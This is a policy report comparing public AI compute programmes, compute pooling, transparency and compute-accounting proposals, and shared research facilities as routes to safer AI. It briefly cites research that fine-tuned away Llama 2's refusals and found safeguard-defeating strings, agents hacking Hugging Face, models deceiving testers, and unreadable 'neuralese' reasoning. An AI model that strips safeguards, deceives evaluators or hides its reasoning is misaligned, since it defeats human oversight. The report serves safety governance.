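Training models from scratch takes the most compute. Suppose a team wants to know whether removing virology papers from the training data makes a model less useful to someone building a biological weapon. The team has to train at least two models, one with the papers and one without, and then repeat the comparison with larger models to see whether the effect holds. Tests of AI agents can also take a lot of compute, because a single attempt may take hours and a fair test needs many attempts.

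Researchers need a model's weights for other experiments, such as studying its inner workings or testing how easily somebody could train its safeguards away. The compute for this may cost very little. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, supported a project that spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. The researchers could do this only because Meta had published the weights.

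Findings from open models sometimes apply to closed ones. Another team that CAIS supported used open models to search automatically for strings of text that defeat safeguards, and some of those strings also worked on GPT-4. For this kind of research, compute and an open model can partly substitute for a company's cooperation.

More computing power can't make up for missing training records. To find out when a model learned to deceive its testers, and which rewards led to this, researchers need versions of the model saved during training and the records of that run. METR is examining such material at OpenAI. Without them, a university with a million chips could train its own deceptive model but couldn't tell how OpenAI's model had learned to deceive.

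### The American and British programmes

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with computers, data and models that universities, federal agencies and companies provide. It has no central supercomputer, and its number of chips isn't fixed because it depends on these contributions. Its corporate partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent.

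*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the resource. The award pays for coordination, training and a website where researchers can find what is available, while the partners still supply the machines. In 2023, a government task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

US-based researchers and educators could apply to the NAIRR Pilot with a description of up to three pages, which staff from the participating computing centres reviewed. The pilot's instructions for its first call emphasised projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to the NSF, which did not break them down by subject. The permanent programme still lists interpretability, security and trust among its goals, but newer American funding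 is mainly for using AI in other sciences. The NSF announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs in August, and *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a much larger programme with a similar aim.

Britain's AI Research Resource has large machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, four in each of its 1,362 nodes. Each node has about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, so the weights of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill most of two nodes. Cambridge's older machine, Dawn, has 1,024 Intel chips. Its newer one, Zenith, opened in June 2026 with AMD chips, but BeBeez's *Cambridge University launches £36m Zenith supercomputer* (2026) reports that the university did not reveal the machine's exact specifications.

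The UK government expects to have invested about £350 million in the Isambard-AI and Dawn sites by 2030, according to its guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. It has promised another £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource (AIRR) 20 times larger than it was in early 2025. Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) reports £750 million for a national AI supercomputer.

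Researchers at British universities, companies, charities and public bodies can apply for up to 10,000 chip-hours through the Gateway route and use them over three months. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. UKRI, the public research funder, reviews these applications lightly and aims to give successful applicants access within two months.

Bigger projects compete in occasional calls for proposals. The largest of 2026, the *AI open access call*, offered up to 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours. Each applicant reviewed up to five other proposals, and the organisers could use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. The organisers can also pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

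That call gave priority to AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medicine and quantum technology. AI safety was not on the list, though a safety team could have applied under the heading of new algorithms. Some safety research does use Isambard-AI, including work on how to train secure agents and how easily others can corrupt them. Slides from a 2024 workshop hosted by STFC (2024), a British research council, show that the machine's planners intended a share for UK AISI, but they don't give its size.

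### Europe's factories and a cluster reserved for safety

The European Union's AI factories combine supercomputers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites. The EU and its member states planned to spend about €10 billion on supercomputers and AI factories between 2021 and 2027. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI.

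Small companies and start-ups can use the factories for free. Under the 2025 rules, they could request up to 5,000 chip-hours to try out an idea, up to 50,000 for a medium-sized project, or more after a fuller review. Scientists applied through separate calls. The routes differed by type of applicant and amount of computing time needed, and none set time aside for safety research.

The EU also plans up to five AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. Safety researchers could do a lot with even one percent of one site's chips, but the Commission mainly wants Europeans to use the sites to train very large models of their own.

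CAIS runs a much smaller cluster exclusively for safety research. In 2025 it had 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. CAIS provides the compute free, along with staff to help people use it. At last report, it was accepting new outside applicants only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. The cluster has supported many papers, including one on a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. A small cluster can evidently support a lot of safety research when safety researchers don't have to compete with other users for it.

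### Public machines and OpenAI's fleet

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A GH200 counts as about one because it contains an H100-type processor, while an A100 counts as a little under a third.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising the same analysis, puts OpenAI's share at roughly 1.7 million.

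| Machines | H100-equivalents | How many times larger OpenAI's fleet is | Training that the machines could do in a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAIS cluster, 256 A100s | 81 | 21,000 | A model with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 310 | A model with 70 billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 70 | One model with as much compute as GPT-4 |
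| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1 | About 80 such models, or four with as much compute as Grok 3 |

Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words on which it trains. These figures assume that every chip works on training for 30 days at 40 percent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Each H100-equivalent then performs about 10²¹ calculations in a month. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and Grok 3 about 4 × 10²⁶, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*

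OpenAI needs much of its fleet to serve customers, so it can't use all of it for training. But the fleet has also grown since 2025. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI, in a memo to investors, put its capacity at 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If its compute has tripled again in 2026, the fleet is now more than 900 times the size of Isambard-AI.

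No researcher gets all of Isambard-AI for a month. The largest possible award in the British call is 1.4 million chip-hours, about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied a Gateway award in 21 seconds and the call's full 8 million chip-hours in under five hours.

On the same assumptions, that award is still enough to train about 47 models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. A team could use them to compare many ways of filtering dangerous material from training data, and repeat each comparison to check that the result was not a fluke. But the team could not find out whether the best method still worked in a model as capable as those OpenAI sells.

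### How much compute a national project could gather

Full consolidation would bring together far more compute than any public programme. Writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho used projections of Nvidia's sales to American customers to estimate that the United States could gather 27 million H100-equivalents for one national project by the end of 2027. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days.

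Berg and Ho also made an estimate based on spending. At the peak of the Apollo programme, the US government spent about 0.8 percent of national income on its space agency, a share equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough compute for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. The two methods agree fairly well, though both assume that no crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, interrupts the supply of chips. Their overall estimate is between the two results, at about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, which is 500 times as many as Grok 3 took and 10,000 times as many as GPT-4.

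Chips have since arrived faster than Berg and Ho projected. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that roughly 16 million of these were running. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year and that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the total grows at the same rate as new capacity, American sites will have received about 36 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 90 million by the end of 2027.

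By this rough calculation, the United States has already passed the 27 million expected for late 2027. Part of the difference arises because Berg and Ho based their estimate on Nvidia's sales, while the newer totals include chips from Google and others. But even if other makers supplied a quarter of the US total, Nvidia's share would still be about 27 million, a year earlier than expected.

Berg and Ho's estimate of the power needed now looks too low. They thought 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million need over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million would need about 18 gigawatts. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but Berg and Ho assumed 40 percent utilisation when calculating power, and a chip running at 40 percent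 of its top speed usually draws well over 40 percent of its full power.

A government would have to take most of this compute from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Merging only the frontier developers would provide much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind has between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Without Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together have at most 6.5 million, less than four times OpenAI's fleet.

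### Why pooling could speed up dangerous AI

Chips that can test a safety method can also train a more powerful model. If several developers each do a similar training run, a merged project could do it once and use the saved compute for safety. It could also use all the chips for one much larger run. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling existing American compute would give one project four to five times as much as the largest developer had, and that training runs would reach a given size about a year sooner, even without extra spending.

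Trial runs would slow this down somewhat, because engineers have to test each increase in scale before they risk months of computing on it. But a merged project could still use its compute to move faster if it chose to. This fits the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which extra resources always bring AGI sooner.

Sharing compute only for safety research avoids most of this danger. If OpenAI lent 1 percent of the fleet it had at the end of 2025, safety researchers would get 17,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Isambard-AI has. Somebody would have to check that borrowers used the chips for safety and that their methods did not mainly make models more capable. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could allocate compute to advance beneficial kinds of AI ahead of others, but existing public programmes mostly choose projects for their scientific or economic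 promise.

### The case for public compute and the objections

Public computing power gives researchers some independence from the companies they study. A professor who relies on free credits from an AI developer may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the developer. A researcher with time on a public machine can test, at least on smaller or open models, a company's claim that a new training method makes models more honest, and can publish the result even if the company dislikes it.

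Researchers can instead rent compute, but the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research, warns in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* that rented machines create security problems, prices are rising, and access may become unreliable. It argues that open models are now good enough for serious safety work and that outside researchers mainly lack secure compute. The institute made this argument while inviting applications for such equipment, but academics' use of compute supports its point about demand. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 British universities ran 414 projects on the national resource, and that national facilities supply just under a third of the advanced compute that academics use.

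Critics can reasonably object that public machines are too small to study the models that matter most, since experiments on weak models may miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in the strongest ones. This objection applies more to training models than to studying those that others have trained. Once a developer publishes the weights of a strong model, researchers can examine it with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. But this research depends on open models staying close to the frontier, and criminals can also use each new open model.

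A larger budget wouldn't necessarily help safety research, because most computing time on public machines goes to other work. That is defensible, since taxpayers may also want cancer treatments and better weather forecasts, but it means a government can announce a twentyfold expansion without promising any more time for alignment. Officials also have an incentive to favour projects with visible economic returns. One study commissioned by the British government estimates that public investment in AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent, but the value of a new product is much easier to include in such a figure than the value of preventing a disaster.

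Public machines also age quickly. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Britain plans a twentyfold expansion in about five years. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will grow 98-fold over the same period, so Britain could meet its target and still end up with a fifth of its former share.

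Keeping up with AI developers would cost more than governments have so far been willing to spend. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Britain's extra £1 billion would cover about 12 days of that spending. A government that mainly wanted to make AI safer could get more for its money by reserving part of an existing machine for safety researchers than by trying to match a developer's computing power.

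### What it replaces of a merger

Public compute helps safety research mainly by allowing more people to do it. A doctoral student in Bristol can run experiments that would otherwise require a job at an AI company. Public compute would add much less to the computing power available to a large merged project. If such a project had 5 million H100-equivalents and used 5 percent of them for safety, it would have 250,000 for that work. Isambard-AI would add only about 2 percent to that, even if it were used only for safety research.

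Safety gains aren't proportional to compute, and an outsider with a modest budget may notice something that a company's own researchers overlooked. Still, the research would have to reduce risk a lot to rival a merger. In the example of five independent developers, research that cut each one's risk from 5 to 4.9 percent would provide about 2 percent of a merger's benefit.

University researchers usually publish, so their findings can reach xAI and the Chinese developers as well as members of the Frontier Model Forum. But companies can ignore those findings, as they can the Alignment Project's. Researchers who use public computers are also less likely than a company's own staff to know which of its safety problems most need solving.

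Public programmes could increase the number of places where a dangerous system might be developed. The University of Bristol says that Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which gives start-ups time on Isambard-AI, makes it easier to enter frontier AI development. Isambard-AI is far too small to train a model that rivals the leading ones, but Europe's gigafactories might bring new developers much closer to the leaders. The existing companies would then face more competition, which could add to the pressure to race.

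Security would improve only if researchers used public machines to develop better defences. Lending secret weights to a university would give thieves one more place to attack, so a developer would probably want something closer to a government-owned secure data centre before it agreed. Researchers could also use public compute to develop ways to verify that a developer has stopped training, which would help companies slow down together. But researchers would again need access that only developers can give to test those methods on real training runs.

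## Opening all research to rivals and auditing how compute is used

Public supercomputers give outsiders access to compute but don't show them how developers use their own. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, made two proposals that would reveal more of what developers do while keeping them separate. One would open nearly all frontier AI research to rivals and the public. The other would have companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute and cap the share they use to make models more capable. Both proposals are designed to reduce race pressure directly and to help developers slow down together, but neither has been tried.

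### Total research transparency

The first proposal is part of Plan A, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China regulate AI jointly, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains why an American president might offer such a deal. In its account, the race has left the government with no control over AI, but analysts insist that China will gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slows down alone.

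Each government would have to check the other's research without relying on trust. A supplement to the scenario, *ai 2040 transparency plan*, proposes confining training and experiments to special research data centres. Companies would own and run these centres, and American and Chinese auditors would monitor the centres. Other data centres would serve customers and could run only approved models.

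In the research centres, model weights and some training data would go into a store that no human could open, including the company's own researchers. Everything else, including code and the AI's written reasoning, would go into a second store, and anyone could request material from it. The connection to the outside would carry only about 1 megabyte per second, and users would bid for a share of it. At that speed, a thief who had the whole connection would need 18 days to extract a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whatever left the centre would also go into a public archive. Members of the public could buy compute in the centres and experiment on half-trained models, as the companies' own staff do.

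Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would make rules in response to the research that companies disclosed. Suppose a company starts training a model that reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. Today its rivals might not find out for months. Under the plan, they would see the experiment almost at once and could object that nobody would be able to check the model's reasoning any more. The two governments would then discuss it and might ban the method, and everyone could see whether the company had stopped.

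The company would also have less reason to try neuralese, because its competitors would get the method as soon as it worked. The AI Futures Project expects sharing research to weaken the race for better algorithms, which it regards as the companies' main protection against competitors. An audit that keeps methods secret would not have this effect, because a company could still hope to profit from neuralese. The company would then have a motive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was harmless.

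### What openness would cost

Ajeya Cotra experienced the alternative to full transparency while working on METR's Frontier Risk Report. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) writes that METR had to justify every question to the companies in advance by showing an obvious link to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers, and when others saw them, they raised points the group had not considered.

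With total transparency, outsiders could examine everything before deciding what mattered. Cotra thinks this would make enforcement almost trivial, and that researchers at competing companies would be the best watchdogs because they have the expertise and the motive. But she doesn't expect it to happen, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system built on outside auditors.

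Openness would also help anyone running a secret AI project. The supplement compares three ways of organising the research centres and estimates how much of the progress in algorithms would leak under each:

| Design | What leaves the research centre | Share of progress that leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, and researchers going home | 47% |
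| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors must stay on site | 14% |

These are very rough guesses from people who say they aren't security experts. If the guesses are about right, ordinary secrecy protects less than one might expect, because researchers remember what they have learned. Only confining the researchers would make a large difference, and the public would then have to rely on the auditors' claims about safety.

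A harder problem is that nobody can withdraw an algorithm after publishing it. If researchers found a much more efficient way to train models, people could use it on open-weight models they had already downloaded, in places no inspector visits. The AI Futures Project's main answer is for regulators to limit the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. But regulators would have to recognise a dangerous idea before it is published, and the system requires researchers to publish almost immediately.

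Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection. Plan A holds back software while the two countries build up enormous amounts of compute. If the deal collapsed, all that compute would be available at once, and an intelligence explosion would go much faster than it would have without the deal.

As the supplement acknowledges, companies that had to publish their results might also avoid research that makes them look bad, such as tests of how often their models misbehave.

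In August the AI Futures Project judged that total transparency makes more sense within an international deal than for the United States alone, which would give its algorithms to China and get nothing back. For a purely American scheme, the project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. Publication would remove the need to argue about what counts as safety research, because a company that disguised capability research as safety work would fund all of it and share the benefits with every competitor. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

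### Accounting for the use of compute

The project's November proposal doesn't require companies to publish their methods. It came after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace" AI (control how fast it advances). Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every such plan depends on knowing what companies do with their chips. For example, if a government bans a type of training, a company can still do it on machines that nobody is monitoring.

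Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into a procedure:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips: who started it, on which type of chip, for how long, and with what model or data. If an AI agent launches an experiment, the log links the two.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer.
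3. An outside auditor checks the logs and the sorting.
4. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something other than capability research.
5. The company moves compute from capability research to other uses, up to an agreed cap.

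Under the strict rule in the second step, reinforcement learning from human feedback would count entirely as capability research, even though it made models safer as well as much more useful. This closes a loophole, but under a cap it would also force safety methods with useful side effects to compete for compute with ordinary product development.

Companies should also face consequences for false reports. Dean and Larsen would first include the figures in the safety frameworks that developers publish under California's SB 53, and later move them into financial filings or another channel with real legal liability. They expect executives who face liability to check their own companies' figures more carefully.

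Their example shows how a company might divide its compute before and after the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safety and other research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
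| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They say this delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

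A cap on a share of compute can't hold back development for long, because total compute keeps growing. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 15 percent of it will equal today's 66 percent after about 13 months. Still, Lifland prefers limiting research over only delaying large training runs. If researchers can keep improving algorithms while they wait for permission to train, the improvements accumulate, and the next model may be suddenly much more capable. China could also steal the unused improvements during the wait.

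### Where safety compute should come from

Larsen and Dean would give most of the freed compute to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers how much a developer could reduce risk by using more compute for safety, and whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single developer during an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The danger is a permanent loss of human control. At any moment, the danger per month is

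[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is how capable the AI is, speed is how fast F is rising, and S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. The h term is the danger of operating a model at that level for another month. The k term is the danger of each further gain in capability. Slowing down therefore prolongs exposure to the first kind of danger, but gives safety researchers more time to reduce both. If the danger adds up to H over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

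A regulator in the model may take away up to 11.5 percent of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff, or about two months of service. If the developer uses this allowance to keep a constant 14.8 percent of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the developer instead starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and returns to 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. Early safety work is more effective because its findings protect every later stage, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because there is less of it and the models are weaker. Capability research doesn't slow down in this version, and the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

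If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. In both cases, the total danger H falls by about half.

Whether safety research could halve the danger depends on how productive it is, which nobody has measured. Gan sets the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which implies that ordinary safety research halves the remaining danger about every eight months. Both percentages come from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the model can't be used to confirm the project's judgements. Gan also assumes that half of the learning from safety research needs no dedicated compute, that safety findings remain useful for stronger models, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the danger continues afterwards, a fixed rule with the same budget leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

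The best source of extra safety compute also depends on the assumptions. In the main version, it should come from customers, because finishing the takeoff sooner will free all the research chips to serve them. Capability research should give up compute too if those chips can't serve customers, or if it uses more than about 64 percent of the developer's compute to begin with, since a small cut to a large share causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, but it suggests that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, as Larsen and Dean propose.

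Gan's equations provide a rough check on their estimate of a year. In the model, research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so halving capability research delays the end of the takeoff by four months, and cutting it from 66 to 15 percent delays the end by about nine months.

### Cheating, outsiders and auditors

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, acknowledges that compute limits are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are fairly easy to game. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes in regulation.

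A company under a cap could pay a start-up to generate training data with the company's own public model. The company's logs would show the start-up as a paying customer, but the work would improve the company's next model. The August proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. A company could also label a capability project as safety research, or run it on rented machines that don't appear in its logs. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method can't withstand such tricks, but believe extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

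If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent. By Gan's equations, the delay would shrink from nine months to seven, so the cap would still work despite an error of this size. Missing an entire data centre in an audit would be a much bigger problem.

Auditing how compute is used requires reading the logs. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI to analyse them. The AI usage cost roughly $400,000, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). A similar investigation every two weeks would cost about $10 million a year, which OpenAI spends in around an hour. Even if a full audit costs many times more, money is a smaller worry than the risk that the auditors' AI may overlook or misreport what another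 AI has done.

The AI Futures Project considers independent firms, a government agency and representatives of rival companies as possible auditors. Rivals would be the most motivated to find cheating, but they would also see exactly how their competitor allocates its research. Embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic are the closest existing example, though they need the company's permission to stay. Companies also don't yet keep the records auditors would need. Gan notes that Anthropic assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that its estimate that safety gets about 6 percent of research compute is based on approximate labels for a single week. The White House Accord requires auditors but doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety.

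Checking China would be harder still. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would use network taps to record the traffic between chips, then examine the recordings on machines with no outside connection. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that such tools aren't ready. Today, a treaty to stop training would probably mean shutting down data centres and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites.

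If only American companies accepted a cap, they might use up most of their lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped completely, because they could no longer copy American advances. A year's delay would therefore leave little margin for error. A smaller American developer outside the cap could also catch up, helped by the extra AI services that the capped companies would be selling. The think tank IFP would shift compute away from automated AI research only after that research passes a defined threshold of risk. Waiting sacrifices less if the danger never appears, but leaves little time to build the auditing system if the danger appears suddenly.

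### How close the proposals come to a merger

Total transparency would remove much of the reward for developing better algorithms first, though companies would still compete on compute, data and customers. Transparency alone could be dangerous, since close rivals who know each other's strength may take more risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Plan A avoids this by also limiting everyone's pace. A cap on capability research is a simpler way to limit pace, but it still leaves the company with the most compute ahead and gives the others a reason to cheat.

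Both proposals would make it much easier for companies to slow down together. Today, a company that pauses can't prove it, whereas audited accounts would show a drop in capability research within two weeks. Other companies could then follow without relying on its word. But disclosure doesn't oblige them to follow, and if they agreed on a cap without the government, they could face the antitrust problems that an agreement to delay releases would raise.

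Unlike a merger, total transparency would probably increase the number of places where a dangerous system could arise. The AI Futures Project wants companies in more countries to catch up, so that nobody can dominate the rest, and expects public training records to expose any secret loyalties built into an AI. This answers the strongest objection to a single project. However, if the number of frontier developers rose from five to ten, and their failures were independent, each would have to cut its risk from 5 to about 2.5 percent to keep the overall risk the same.

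Plan A would make safety findings available to everyone, including academics whom a merged project might exclude. The accounting scheme would spread few findings because it reveals how much compute a company uses for safety but little of what its researchers learn.

Plan A would do more to increase the resources for safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, research that doesn't advance capabilities gains 7 percent of the company's compute. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, that would be about 119,000 H100-equivalents, or 22 times as many as Isambard-AI has. It would also let far more people work on the latest models, although they would have to pay for their compute.

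The two proposals differ most on security. Compute accounts don't protect model weights, and detailed logs would give spies something new to steal. Plan A would give away most algorithms but guard the weights more closely than any developer does now, partly by putting several companies' data centres on the same monitored campus.

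## A single high-security research facility

At a shared research facility, people from rival developers would work together on the same machines and sometimes on the same models, whereas on Plan A's monitored campus each company would still own its data centre. Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came close, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

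Supporters often compare such a facility with CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. But physicists at CERN don't lose customers when they share a result, and the proposals for AI differ widely on what companies would have to move to the shared site:

| Design | What moves to the site | What developers still do elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research only | Joint safety experiments, with access to companies' models | Everything they do now |
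| The riskiest work | Dangerous experiments and the largest training runs | Products, and models below a set level of risk |
| All frontier development | Every frontier model | Narrow AI, such as tools for reading medical scans |

### Moving only safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the first design as an "AI Safety Project". It would have a lot of compute, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with developers. It would recruit leading experts in AI and AI safety, and its equipment and reputation might also attract researchers from other fields. Governments, companies and non-profits could take part. The Project would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own other inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

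Ho and colleagues do not estimate how much compute the Project would need. To train one model a month with as much compute as GPT-4 required, it would need about 21,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Developers could easily spare that much, but they would be more reluctant to hand over their models.

The Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Researchers who left would see less of how developers train their models, and fewer people inside the companies would notice problems. Ho and colleagues suggest letting company researchers hold a second post at the Project or advise it.

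Access to models could also lead to leaks. A visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or work out how the developer built it. The Project could therefore restrict its membership, show researchers only what they need, and review their work internally. People who design evaluations often need only an ordinary interface for sending questions, and those who study a model's inner workings need its weights but may be able to use an older model.

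These remedies conflict. A researcher with two jobs could carry a rival's secrets back to their employer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, warns that some technical ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The Project could forbid researchers to use at one job what they learn at the other, but then the second job would do little to help their employers. Older models are also of little use for studying dangers that appear only in the newest ones.

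Embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic partly avoid the access problem, because the weights don't have to leave the company. The Project would still let researchers run the same experiment on models from all five leading American developers and compare the results directly.

### Moving the riskiest work

Samuel Hammond proposed the second design in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. His project would have five functions:

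1. The heads of the leading AI companies would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules.
2. The government would build secure data centres with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful AI could not escape onto the internet.
3. Companies would have to work together on safety research, and to train and test risky models in these centres.
4. Academics and other outside scientists could study the inner workings of large models.
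5. The government could train models for its own use, which would protect its data and serve as a hedge against corporate power.

Hammond divides AI work into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories:

| Tier | Hammond's example from 2023 | What companies must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Products that use or extend existing models | Nothing new |
| Orange | Models slightly more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans confidentially, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private |
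| Red | Very large training runs and deliberately dangerous experiments | Work only in secure government data centres |

The companies would remain separate. Each could do its own red work under official supervision, but all would follow a joint plan for building and testing the most powerful models. Officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the project. Participation would be compulsory, so xAI couldn't stay out as it has with the Frontier Model Forum, and no company could leave when it was ahead.

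Which work moved to the site would depend on where officials drew the red line. Leading developers passed Hammond's orange example long ago. If officials never moved the line, all frontier training would soon be red, and the second design would turn into the third. If they raised it for every new generation of models, dangerous work might stay outside the site. Hammond suggests using training compute as a rough measure and lowering the limit when researchers find more efficient methods.

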